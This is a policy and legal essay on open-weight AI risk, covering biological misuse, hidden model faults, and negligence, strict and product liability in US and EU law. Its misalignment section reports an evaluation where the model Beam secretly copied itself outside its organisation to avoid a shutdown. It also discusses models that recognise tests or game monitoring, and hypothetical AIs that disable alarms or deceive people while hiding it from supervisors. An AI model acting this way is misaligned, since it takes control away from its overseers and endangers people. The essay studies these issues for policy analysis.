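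In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that attackers could outpace defenders in biology. He assumed that attackers could make a pandemic virus from widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Hugging Face could analyse the attack against it in hours because all the work was on computers. A model might help to design a vaccine just as quickly, but people would still have to test and manufacture it and give it to millions of patients.

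Supporters of open release can reply that a dangerous answer is only one part of an attack. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to other places where society can stop one, such as the companies that sell synthetic biology services. Kapoor and colleagues also cited two studies from 2024 in which language models were not significantly more helpful than the internet for finding information for a biological attack. But those studies predate today's open models, which beat experts on several tests of biological knowledge. Controls on suppliers would help a lot if an attacker had to buy something unusual, but much less if Amodei is right about the materials. He wants tests before release to settle the question, which present evidence leaves open.

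### When the model itself misbehaves

Kapoor and colleagues' definition covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out harm from a misaligned model. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release worsens loss of control, and some facts support this. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed. Public weights also let many more people look for faults. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, which it could not have done with Claude.

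But a lack of evidence is less reassuring when developers can't observe the copies. Tse and colleagues say the flaws that could spread from one model to many products include an ability to game monitoring after deployment. A model with that ability is already partly out of its operators' control.

Reflection AI's tests of Beam show how easily a serious fault could escape notice. The company wrote 16 scenarios in which a model had an ordinary job and an opportunity to weaken some control over itself. It ran each scenario 20 times, using another AI system to simulate the environment and grade the result. Beam never resisted shutdown or undermined oversight in the scenarios that tested for this. But in another scenario, when it learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish its job, it began copying itself outside the organisation so that the copy could finish the work.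 It didn't disclose this, and it had usually acknowledged beforehand that such copying was not allowed.

The company gives a rate of 0.3 for this type of behaviour across three scenarios, but every instance came from that one. If the grader discarded few runs, Beam did it in about 18 of 20 runs. A tester who left that scenario out would have found no unauthorised copying. Reflection AI stresses that Beam was trying to finish its task, not preserve itself, and rates the risk as Limited. It may be correct about the motive, but an operator who had ordered a shutdown would still have a copy running elsewhere. Several of the other models scored zero only because they failed to notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so a more capable model could well do worse on this test.

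A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, reports that Kimi K3 almost always showed signs of recognising the tests, and that its misaligned behaviour varied several-fold between two set-ups. The group has published its logs, so others can check its findings. Reflection AI discarded runs in which Beam seemed to recognise a test, but it accepts that a model may do so without showing it.

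Outside scrutiny can shorten the time before someone finds a fault, while the lack of recall can lengthen the time that the fault does damage. Suppose that 10,000 organisations use a model with a hidden fault. If it is a closed model and the developer finds the fault after 30 days and withdraws it, the organisations have faced 300,000 days of exposure between them. If it is an open model, outside researchers might find the fault after only 10 days. Even if 80% of the organisations then switch at once, the other 20% could keep the faulty version for the rest of the year:

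10,000 × 10 + 2,000 × 355 = 810,000 days

With these invented numbers, open release leads to less exposure only if fewer than about 6% of users keep the faulty version. An open-weight developer can't reliably find out how many do.

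## Negligence when someone else misuses or changes the model

In the United States, tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that American bills to make software developers generally liable have mostly failed, but that tort law applies anyway.

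Suppose a criminal downloads a free model, removes its refusals and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because her doctors can't see her records. To win a negligence suit against the developer, her family must establish five things:

1. Duty: the developer owed people like the patient reasonable care when it released the model.
2. Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken.
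3. Factual cause: if the developer had taken proper care, the patient would not have died.
4. Legal cause: the developer's carelessness is closely enough connected to her death for a court to hold it responsible, despite the criminal's own choice.
5. Damage: she suffered a kind of harm that negligence law compensates.

The family can easily show damage because the patient died, but many other victims would struggle to. Negligence law protects people against purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If the criminal had only emptied the patient's bank account, the developer could argue that it owed her nothing. The same argument could defeat many claims over bank break-ins like those in South Korea.

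Factual cause is harder to prove. The developer can argue that the criminal would have used another free model and done the same damage. It can also argue that its carelessness made no difference. If it skipped a safety test, for example, the family must show that the test would have found the danger and that the developer would then have changed the model or kept it private.

### Duty and the free gift

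The developer never dealt with the patient or the criminal, and American courts are wary of making one stranger responsible for another's crimes. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, which says judges should consider public policy before letting juries decide whether a shop was careless to sell someone a car or a gun. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. A general-purpose model also has many lawful uses, and a broad duty of care could discourage developers from offering them.

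Some people in the AI industry seem to think that developers should owe no duty of care when others misuse their models. Ramakrishnan calls that view "doctrinally and normatively indefensible" but leaves open how far the duty should extend.

A developer might also argue that it isn't liable because it gave the model away. Until the mid-twentieth century, many American courts protected charities from negligence suits, so a patient hurt by a careless charity hospital might get no compensation. Courts have since largely abandoned that rule. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that the supposed immunity of open-source AI depends on the same discredited idea, that someone who gives something away need not take care.

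Choi's *Tainted Source Code* (2025) makes a similar argument about ordinary open-source software, comparing it to donated food and blood. Under judge-made law, a donor's charitable purpose does not affect liability, though legislatures later gave some donors limited protection. Few legal scholars have wanted to treat code the same way, and Choi cites a literature review that found no article in favor of making open-source developers liable. One reason is that a large damages claim would seem harsh against someone like the unpaid volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers. He ran it alone until strangers pressured him into sharing control, and in 2024 one of them added a hidden way in for attackers.

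Choi's argument refutes the claim that developers are automatically immune, but it doesn't prove that any particular developer was careless. It is especially strong against companies that publish weights to sell chips or cloud services, since they aren't acting as charities. Atkinson (2025) also argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open and closed developers should meet the same standards, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. A developer also can't rely on a licence that disclaims all liability, because the patient never agreed to it.

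A better reply from supporters of open release is that responsibility should follow control. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, points out that someone who runs a fraudulent Drupal site controls its content and should answer for it. The Drupal project answers for its own decisions, such as how it handles reports of security flaws. In AI, the developer controls training, testing and release; the product builder controls what the model can access; and the user controls whether to misuse it deliberately.

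This is a good way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't free the developer of it. The essay accepts that the release of a very dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over it. If so, the developer should be especially careful when releasing it. The principle helps developers more with ordinary misuse, which product builders and users can still prevent.

### How much care is enough

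In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could prevent. Lawyers usually write his formula as B < P × L. Because B already stands for the developer's gain from release, C can stand for the cost of care instead:

**C < P × L**

P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. If C is smaller than P × L, a reasonable developer takes the precaution.

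Suppose a test costs $2m to run before a model's release. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous skill its developer doesn't know about, and the test would find such a skill 60% of the time. If the test found one, the developer would spend $20m removing it, which would lower the chance of a $2bn attack by 5 percentage points.

P = 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.003

P × L = 0.003 × $2bn = $6m

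C = $2m + (0.10 × 0.60 × $20m) = $3.2m

The test costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, so skipping it would be careless. But if a similar model is already public, removing the skill might lower the chance of an attack by only 1 percentage point. The expected harm prevented (P × L) is then $1.2m, and the developer may reasonably skip the test.

The benefits of the release matter too. Suppose that removing the skill also has a 6% chance of delaying the model, and that a delay would cost the people waiting to use it $50m. This adds $3m to C, bringing the cost of care to $6.2m, slightly more than the $6m of harm it should prevent. Ramakrishnan considers it a major advantage of negligence that it takes account of benefits to other people. A free release can therefore get some credit for its usefulness without getting immunity.

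Any court would have rougher numbers than these, and the jury would see them only after an attack had shown that the danger was real. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, warns that juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible. Insurers might then refuse to cover AI companies, and only the richest companies could pay for their own losses.

A developer can't avoid liability for negligence just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. The case suggests that the nine organisations in Casper and colleagues' survey that reported no tests of hostile fine-tuning could not defend themselves by showing that others commonly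 reported none either. Kierans and colleagues think voluntary standards could help courts decide what is reasonable, even where no regulator enforces them.

Negligence law can also give a developer a reason not to test. If a test finds a danger and the developer publishes the model anyway, the victim's lawyers can use the results to show that the developer knew about the risk. The victim may then win punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the wrongdoer. Ramakrishnan warns that this could discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Test records can also help a careful developer defend itself, but a developer that expects bad results might prefer not to have any.

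### When a crime breaks the causal chain

American courts usually hold that a stranger's crime breaks the causal chain if the defendant had no reason to expect it. The chain can remain intact if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a quarry that leaves dynamite in an unlocked shed can't easily shift all the blame to a thief who uses it, because the risk of theft is the reason to lock the shed.

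Kierans and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. The comparison fits a developer whose weak security lets a thief steal its weights, but it fits publication less well because publishing weights isn't a security failure. The family of the hospital patient must instead argue that the decision to publish was careless.

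The developer knew that some people would misuse the model, although it could not have known who. A court would probably require more than this general knowledge, since otherwise the makers of knives and email programs would be liable for many crimes. It might look, for example, for an unusually severe danger, a test result the developer ignored, or an easy precaution the developer didn't take. According to the essay on dri.es, a bar in many states may be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. But unlike the bar, which can see its customer, the publisher of a model usually can't see who downloads it or what they intend.

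The law on gun makers seems to offer only a partial comparison. A 2005 federal law protects them from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and other companies because Mexico had not plausibly shown that they aided illegal gun sales. Congress has given AI developers no such protection, so the ruling doesn't settle what they owe under ordinary negligence law. The products also differ. A gun shop can refuse a suspicious buyer, but no one screens the people who download a public model. Guns are made as weapons, though, while most people use general-purpose models for harmless work.

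File-sharing software is a closer comparison in one respect, because people could download it freely and use it unsupervised. In a 2005 case against Grokster, the Supreme Court held that a company could be liable for its users' copyright violations if it distributed software in order to encourage them. Failing to filter out illegal files was not enough without other evidence of that purpose. The patient's family doesn't need to prove such a purpose, because a developer can be negligent without wanting anyone to commit a crime. The Grokster rule would better fit someone who removes a model's refusals and advertises the result to criminals, although it too comes from copyright law.

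### Chatbot lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

The main recent lawsuits involve closed services, so they give only indirect guidance about open weights. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother proceed with most of her case against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Dupré's *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit* reports that Conway wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also kept Google in the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, the claims against Google relied partly on the cloud computing it had supplied, which Conway saw as more than an ordinary business service.

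This could help people who want to sue companies further up the supply chain. But Google had close ties to Character.AI, whereas an open-weight developer may never have heard of the firm that uses its model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a verdict on whether either company was negligent.

A case about a killing raises the problem of intervening crime more directly. A man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside a separate state case over his mother's death. The claims include negligent design and failure to warn, but the ruling didn't decide whether OpenAI owed the mother a duty or caused her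 death.

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died, raise both questions. One complaint alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman when the student union was busy, how certain guns worked and which kinds of shootings got attention. It argues that OpenAI should have designed the system to connect his questions and alert a human. Brown (2026) replies in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that people have innocent reasons to ask each question and that the gunman may have asked them in separate conversations.

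OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State University (FSU) shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026). It also denies liability for the criminal use of factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). Mathur-Ashton reported on 25 November 2026 that the company had asked the court to dismiss the revised suits (*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In separate cases over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI rejects a comparison with psychotherapists, who may have to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026).

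Even if the victims win, their arguments about warning signs won't work well against an open-weight developer, which can't see conversations on a private copy. Victims would have to argue that the developer was negligent in releasing the model or in how it trained the model.

### Three cases under current law

The hospital attack, in which a criminal modifies the model, is a difficult case for the victim. The developer can't claim to be surprised by the modification, since removing refusals is cheap and common. But Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to steal from a crypto wallet, and doubts that its developer should pay merely for making it available. The patient's family needs evidence of a more specific failure. If the developer's own tests showed that the model could disable hospital networks, and it released the model without taking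 an affordable precaution, a judge might well let a jury decide. Without such evidence, the developer would probably win.

The developer faces a greater risk of liability when an unmodified model causes damage without anyone asking it to. Suppose a model running a warehouse's cooling system turns off an alarm because the alarm keeps interrupting its work. Ammonia then leaks and injures a worker. No criminal act breaks the causal chain. The warehouse company may be liable for giving the model access to the alarm, but the developer may also be liable if it failed to test for this behaviour or knew about it and gave no warning.

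In California, neither company can defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. Ramakrishnan thinks developers elsewhere would also struggle to argue that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, because a court could ask why they released the model at all. The worker must still prove a lack of care. Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough to get a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, but courts haven't generally adopted that rule for AI models. If the model had defrauded the worker instead of injuring her, she would probably have no negligence claim against the developer, because her loss would be purely financial.

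Suppose that a university fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases and accidentally weakens a safeguard against dangerous advice. A patient follows such advice from the model and is seriously ill for months. If the university skipped reasonable tests, it is the party most likely to be liable. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a university receives the weights under a commercial agreement, and argues that the developer shouldn't pay unless it had some reason to expect the university to be careless.

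Open release changes this a little, because the developer doesn't choose who modifies its model and should expect some of them to be careless. Providing safety tests and a warning that even harmless training data can weaken refusals would be a very small burden on the developer, so Hand's formula favours doing both. If the developer provided them and the university ignored them, the developer has a strong defence. If the developer knew of the problem and said nothing, both it and the university could be liable, since foreseeable carelessness is less likely than a crime to break the causal chain. Some courts would also presume that the university would have followed a warning. If both took reasonable care, the patient can't recover from either in negligence and would have to rely on liability without fault.

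### Proving which model the attacker used

An attacker who uses a private copy of an open-weight model may leave no record of that use except on their own computer. Police could find the weights on a seized machine, or a cloud company's logs could show which model the attacker ran. If neither happens, the victim may not know which developer to sue.

The victim normally has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose an attacker used one of four open models, and nothing suggests that any one is more likely than the others. The chance that the attacker used any particular model is 25%, so a claim against any one developer would normally fail, even if all four had been careless.

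Courts have sometimes relaxed this rule. DES, a drug taken during pregnancy, had harmed the daughters of women who took it, and the daughters often couldn't identify which company had made the pills. In 1980 California's highest court allowed them to recover from manufacturers according to their shares of the market. This approach would be hard to apply to AI models, because models differ in their abilities and safeguards, whereas the drug companies had made essentially the same product. Free models also have no sales from which to calculate market shares, and downloads are a poor substitute.

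Other rules help only after the victim has identified the model. In 1998, a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. The hospital patient's family could use this rule to argue that skipping a precaution contributed to the harm, but not to find out whose model the criminal had used.

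Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to publish their weights. A developer that offers its model through a closed service may keep records that connect it to a crime, while publishing the weights makes that connection harder to prove. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury could decide that publishing the weights was itself careless. But the victim can make that argument only after finding out whose weights were used.

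## Liability without proof of fault

A patient who falls ill after following advice from a university's fine-tuned model can't win a negligence claim if the university and the original developer both took reasonable care. Two other parts of tort law don't require her to prove carelessness.

Strict liability makes people pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. American courts apply it to a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of dynamite rubble hitting someone nearby and a pet tiger biting off a neighbour's hand. The blaster and the tiger's owner must pay even if they took reasonable precautions.

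Product liability applies to the makers and sellers of products, and the victim must show that the product was defective. In the United States, the defect can be a flaw in one particular item, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Ramakrishnan notes that claims about designs and warnings are often close to negligence. If a criminal uses a model that works exactly as its developer intended, a victim suing under product liability would still have to show that the model was defective. Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity could make the developer pay without that proof, just as a blaster pays for harm even when the dynamite works perfectly.

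### Care and the amount of activity

The legal economist Steven Shavell argued that negligence controls how carefully people do something, while strict liability also controls how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger more pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call the detour careless. If the driver had to pay for every accident regardless of care, he would take the long route only when the view was worth the added risk.

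The same reasoning applies to releasing models. Suppose a developer could publish four versions of a model in a year, each worth less to it than the one before. Testing each version costs $5m and lowers its expected harm from $60m to $40m, and no further precaution is worth its cost. The example leaves out any benefit to outsiders for now.

| Version | Developer's gain after testing | Expected harm that remains | Value to society |
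|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85m | $40m | +$45m |
| 2 | $55m | $40m | +$15m |
| 3 | $25m | $40m | −$15m |
| 4 | $5m | $40m | −$35m |

Under negligence, the developer tests and publishes all four versions and owes nothing because it was careful. Society gains $10m in total. Under strict liability, the developer also tests every version it publishes, because $5m of testing saves $20m in damages. But it must also pay for the remaining $40m of harm, so it stops after version 2, and society gains $60m.

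The amount of activity matters even more with open weights than with driving. A driver can slow down at any moment, but an open-weight developer takes most of its precautions before publication, and attackers can remove many of them afterwards. Even reasonable care may therefore leave a lot of harm, and whether to publish at all may be the most important decision a liability rule can affect.

### Weil's case for strict liability

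*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that developers take too much risk because other people bear much of it. Weil prefers liability to a tax. A carbon tax makes sense because emissions are easy to measure, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to one power station. With AI, he argues, the danger a decision adds is hard to measure, but the harm is easier to trace to a particular system afterwards. Liability works better for closed services than for open-weight models, since an attacker's private copy may leave no trace.

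Weil thinks negligence law leaves a large gap. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a longer law review article, says that the victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. As he reads current law, refraining from building or deploying the model doesn't count as such a precaution. A developer could therefore escape liability when its model causes harm that nobody knows how to predict or prevent.

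Strict liability would also give developers a reason to invent new safeguards, because they would expect to pay for harm even when no existing precaution could have prevented it. Negligence requires only precautions that already exist, so a court would be unlikely to find a developer negligent for not using a tamper-resistant safeguard that nobody has managed to build.

Courts could impose liability without proof of fault under the existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities. The rule covers uncommon activities that create a foreseeable and very significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties could qualify. He would rather have legislatures decide, because they can warn developers in advance by passing a statute, while courts must wait for someone to sue.

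Even Weil doesn't expect liability to cover all the effects of open release. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of its Llama 4. But suppose Chinese developers learned from Llama 4 and caught up, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system then hurt someone. No court would make Meta pay for that, so Weil suggests that open release may also need some direct regulation.

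### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

Some disasters would be so costly that no developer or insurer could pay for them. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. A court would add punitive damages to the victims' ordinary compensation.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug has trouble finding participants, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn.

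Ordinary damages = 100 × $100,000 = $10m

Expected cost of the catastrophe = 0.002 × $1tn = $2bn

Each participant would receive $20m in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

This would give developers a reason to worry about catastrophes they could never pay for. But the law would have to change a good deal. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and courts have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Courts also hesitate to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and here they would be 200 times larger. Judges would find it hard to make an exception for AI alone, so Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks legislation is the likelier route and also suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

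The award would depend heavily on the jury's guess at the chance of catastrophe. If the jury put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2bn to $200m. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

A more serious problem is that a catastrophe may happen without a smaller accident first. If there were only a 10% chance of a warning like the clinical trial, the developer would expect to pay $200m for a $2bn risk. Multiplying the award by ten would correct the incentive only if the developer could pay $20bn, and few could. Weil accepts that his plan works poorly if developers expect few warnings. He also worries that they will learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. He would therefore base the award partly on how much the precautions against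 the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence. A court can decide that an activity is too dangerous to carry on at all, however carefully someone does it. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A British judge wrote in a 1951 case that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk to others. Similarly, a jury could find that publishing a model was careless because nobody knew how to make it safe. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's misaligned behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions.

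The legal gap is therefore smaller than Weil suggests, but Shavell's point still matters in less extreme cases. A jury would have to see that $40m of expected harm outweighed a gain of $25m to stop version 3 in the table, when nobody knows either figure exactly. Under strict liability, the developer would make that comparison itself before release.

The rule on abnormally dangerous activities also fits open release badly. American courts usually apply it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell or distribute them. Misuse is especially hard to cover because the danger comes partly from the criminal. A misaligned model can be dangerous without any criminal, but a court might still decide that the firm running the model, not the developer, was carrying on the activity. At least in the latest Restatement, the rule also excludes activities in common usage. Few organisations can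 train a leading model, but many people can run one after its release, so the result may depend on which activity the court considers.

Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to only partly solve the problem that negligence liability discourages testing. The victim would no longer have to show what the developer knew, but evidence that the developer knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence about the cause of the harm more damaging to the developer, because that evidence may be all the victim needs.

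Strict liability still requires victims to prove what caused their harm, which is harder with open weights. Suppose a developer expects a hosted service to cause $100m of harm, 80% of which victims could trace to the model through the service's records. Publishing the weights would cause $200m of harm, but victims could trace only 20% of it. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $80m for the hosted service and $40m for publishing, so the more harmful choice is cheaper. Now suppose a jury would consider the hosted service reasonable and publication careless. Under negligence, the developer would expect to pay nothing for the hosted service and $40m for publishing. Negligence favours the safer choice in this example, although a developer that published would still pay for only a fifth of the harm.

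Under negligence, a victim who proves that a developer skipped a test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury. Weil considers this a major obstacle because AI models are so hard to understand. Strict liability removes this requirement, but the victim must still prove which model caused the harm.

Ramakrishnan adds that judges often accept weaker proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove fault, so they would have less reason to present evidence of carelessness. Judges might then dismiss more cases for lack of proof of causation, though he calls this speculative. The public might also learn less about how developers behave, because victims would have less reason to investigate it. For example, the lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety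 evaluation into a week.

Despite these arguments, Ramakrishnan is not satisfied with liability of any kind. He suggests, for example, that legislatures could order extra damages from developers that failed to look for or disclose the harm their models did. He also thinks the law needs safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

### When full liability stops a good release

Strict liability can also deter releases that would benefit society, because the developer pays for all the harm but isn't paid for all the benefits. In the earlier example, publishing a model gave its developer $100m and other people $200m. The expected harm was $200m if the release added 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster, and $500m if it added 5. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would keep the model closed in both cases, although society would gain from its release in the first case.

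The table compares what the developer would gain or lose under five rules.

| Rule | 2 points: society gains $100m | 5 points: society loses $200m |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays nothing | +$100m | +$100m |
| Developer pays for all the harm | −$100m | −$400m |
| Developer pays for all the harm and receives a $200m reward | +$100m | −$200m |
| Developer pays for a third of the harm | +$33m | −$67m |
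| Developer pays only if a court correctly finds the release careless | +$100m | −$400m |

The last three rules all give the right decision in both cases. A reward equal to the benefit to other people makes the developer's gain the same as society's. The reward doesn't have to be exact, since any amount between $100m and $400m would allow the good release and stop the bad one. But a government that paid $500m by mistake would make the harmful release profitable.

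Charging for a third of the harm works because the developer receives a third of the total benefit. But it weakens the incentive to buy safeguards. In the 2-point case, a $50m safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $100m of harm. A developer that paid for all the harm and received the reward would buy it, but one that paid for only a third of the harm would not, because it would save only $33m.

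Negligence can lead to the right decision without a reward, but only if the court can estimate the benefits and harms of the release reasonably well. Under any of these rules, a court could also charge the developer for harm that would have happened without the release. In the example, a rival publishes an equivalent model after four months, so this release is responsible only for the harm before then. If attackers kept using the first model for a full year and the court ignored that they could have switched to the rival's, the developer's expected bill in the 2-point case would be $600m instead of $200m.

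Weil writes that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. In this example, that is true only if the developer also receives the benefits. Weil recommends separate subsidies for AI work that helps other people. An English judge wrote in 1880 that if a dangerous machine doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan, however, writes that fear of liability has probably driven useful products, including vaccines, off the market.

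He also doubts that a general subsidy would solve the problem. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably harmless but could help a criminal. A developer that must pay for any resulting crime has a reason to make the model refuse, even if it receives a large grant for its overall work. With open weights, criminals could remove the refusal, while many honest users would accept it. The developer might instead remove a whole subject from the training data, which would be harder to reverse but would also make the model less useful to honest researchers.

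The effect of liability also depends on the developer's size. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to legal scholar Kevin Frazier's concern that differing state liability rules would slow innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. A single national rule would remove those differences, but strict liability would still heavily burden a university lab that earns nothing from a release.

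The 2-point case is a good argument against strict liability for every harm from every open model, unless developers also receive a reward. It is much weaker when the possible harm is far greater than any likely benefit, as might be true of a model that could design a new pandemic virus.

Legislatures could therefore limit strict liability to especially dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that they could define these clearly. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify. But a model that finds flaws in complicated software might help both attackers and defenders, and one that finds flaws in simple software is even less dangerous. He argues that any dividing line would depend on the same comparison of risks and benefits that courts already make in negligence cases. This is a fair objection for cyberattack, where defenders also gain from open models. A narrow rule might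 be easier to write for abilities with few legitimate uses.

### Product liability and free downloads

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In the Character.AI case, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as one. An appeals court in Missouri did the same with Lyft's ride-hailing app in 2025, while a California state court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products.

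Even if a model is a product, American product liability applies only when someone sells it or distributes it commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release might count as commercial if the developer uses it to promote another part of its business. Alibaba could fall under this rule if it publishes Qwen to attract customers to its cloud. A release without any commercial motive almost certainly wouldn't count, so a volunteer group such as EleutherAI would probably be exempt. Product liability also doesn't cover a thief's use of stolen weights or a model that the developer uses only internally.

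Courts could extend the rule to non-commercial releases, but the results might be harsh. Because everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product, a hobbyist who built a free app from a defective model might then owe damages along with the developer.

When product liability applies, it can help the victim considerably. Under a standard California jury instruction, the victim must show that the product's design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury also considers whether a safer design was feasible and how much it would have cost. A victim of a biological attack could argue that filtering the training data would have been a safer and affordable design. The developer could answer that filtering also removes useful knowledge and that the attacker could have supplied the missing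 material in a prompt.

Victims would have more trouble holding a model's developer strictly liable when another company caused the defect. Courts have refused to hold the manufacturer of a non-defective component strictly liable for a defective finished product, partly because the manufacturer can't insure against every use of the component. The developer of a non-defective general-purpose model could make the same argument if a deployer built a dangerous product from it.

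### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 gives European victims a clearer route to compensation. It expressly defines software as a product, and its preamble lists AI systems as a kind of software. The victim must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

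The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The preamble describes this software as something people can freely use, modify and redistribute, so a model whose licence restricts commercial use might not qualify. A free download can still be commercial, because the directive's definition of supplying a product covers supply "in return for payment or free of charge". A university that shares a model for research is probably exempt. A company that publishes weights to sell cloud services has a weaker claim to the exemption, but the directive doesn't mention that business model, so courts will have to decide.

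If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, a person harmed by a defect in the model can sue that company but not the model's original developer. The warehouse worker injured by the ammonia leak could therefore have a claim against the firm that sold the cooling system, even if volunteers developed the model inside it.

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set the threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that European guidelines on general-purpose AI give modifiers the duties of a model provider only after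 a significant modification, although people can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power. The directive's test suits this problem better because it depends on what the change does rather than how much computing it takes.

But under this test, an open-weight developer's own risk assessment could be used against it. Open-weight developers expect people to fine-tune their models, so a thorough assessment will cover fine-tuning. A modifier might then argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. The developer could still escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model.

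The directive is also less strict than Weil's proposal. A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That defence might cover some of the unpredictable behaviour that worries Weil most, although member states may remove it under certain conditions. If a criminal misuses a model, the criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the developer's liability for a defect, but the victim must still show that the model was defective and not merely useful to the criminal.

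To help victims with evidence, courts can order a company to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules should help people injured by a known model whose workings nobody can explain, but they will help much less if nobody knows which model the attacker used.

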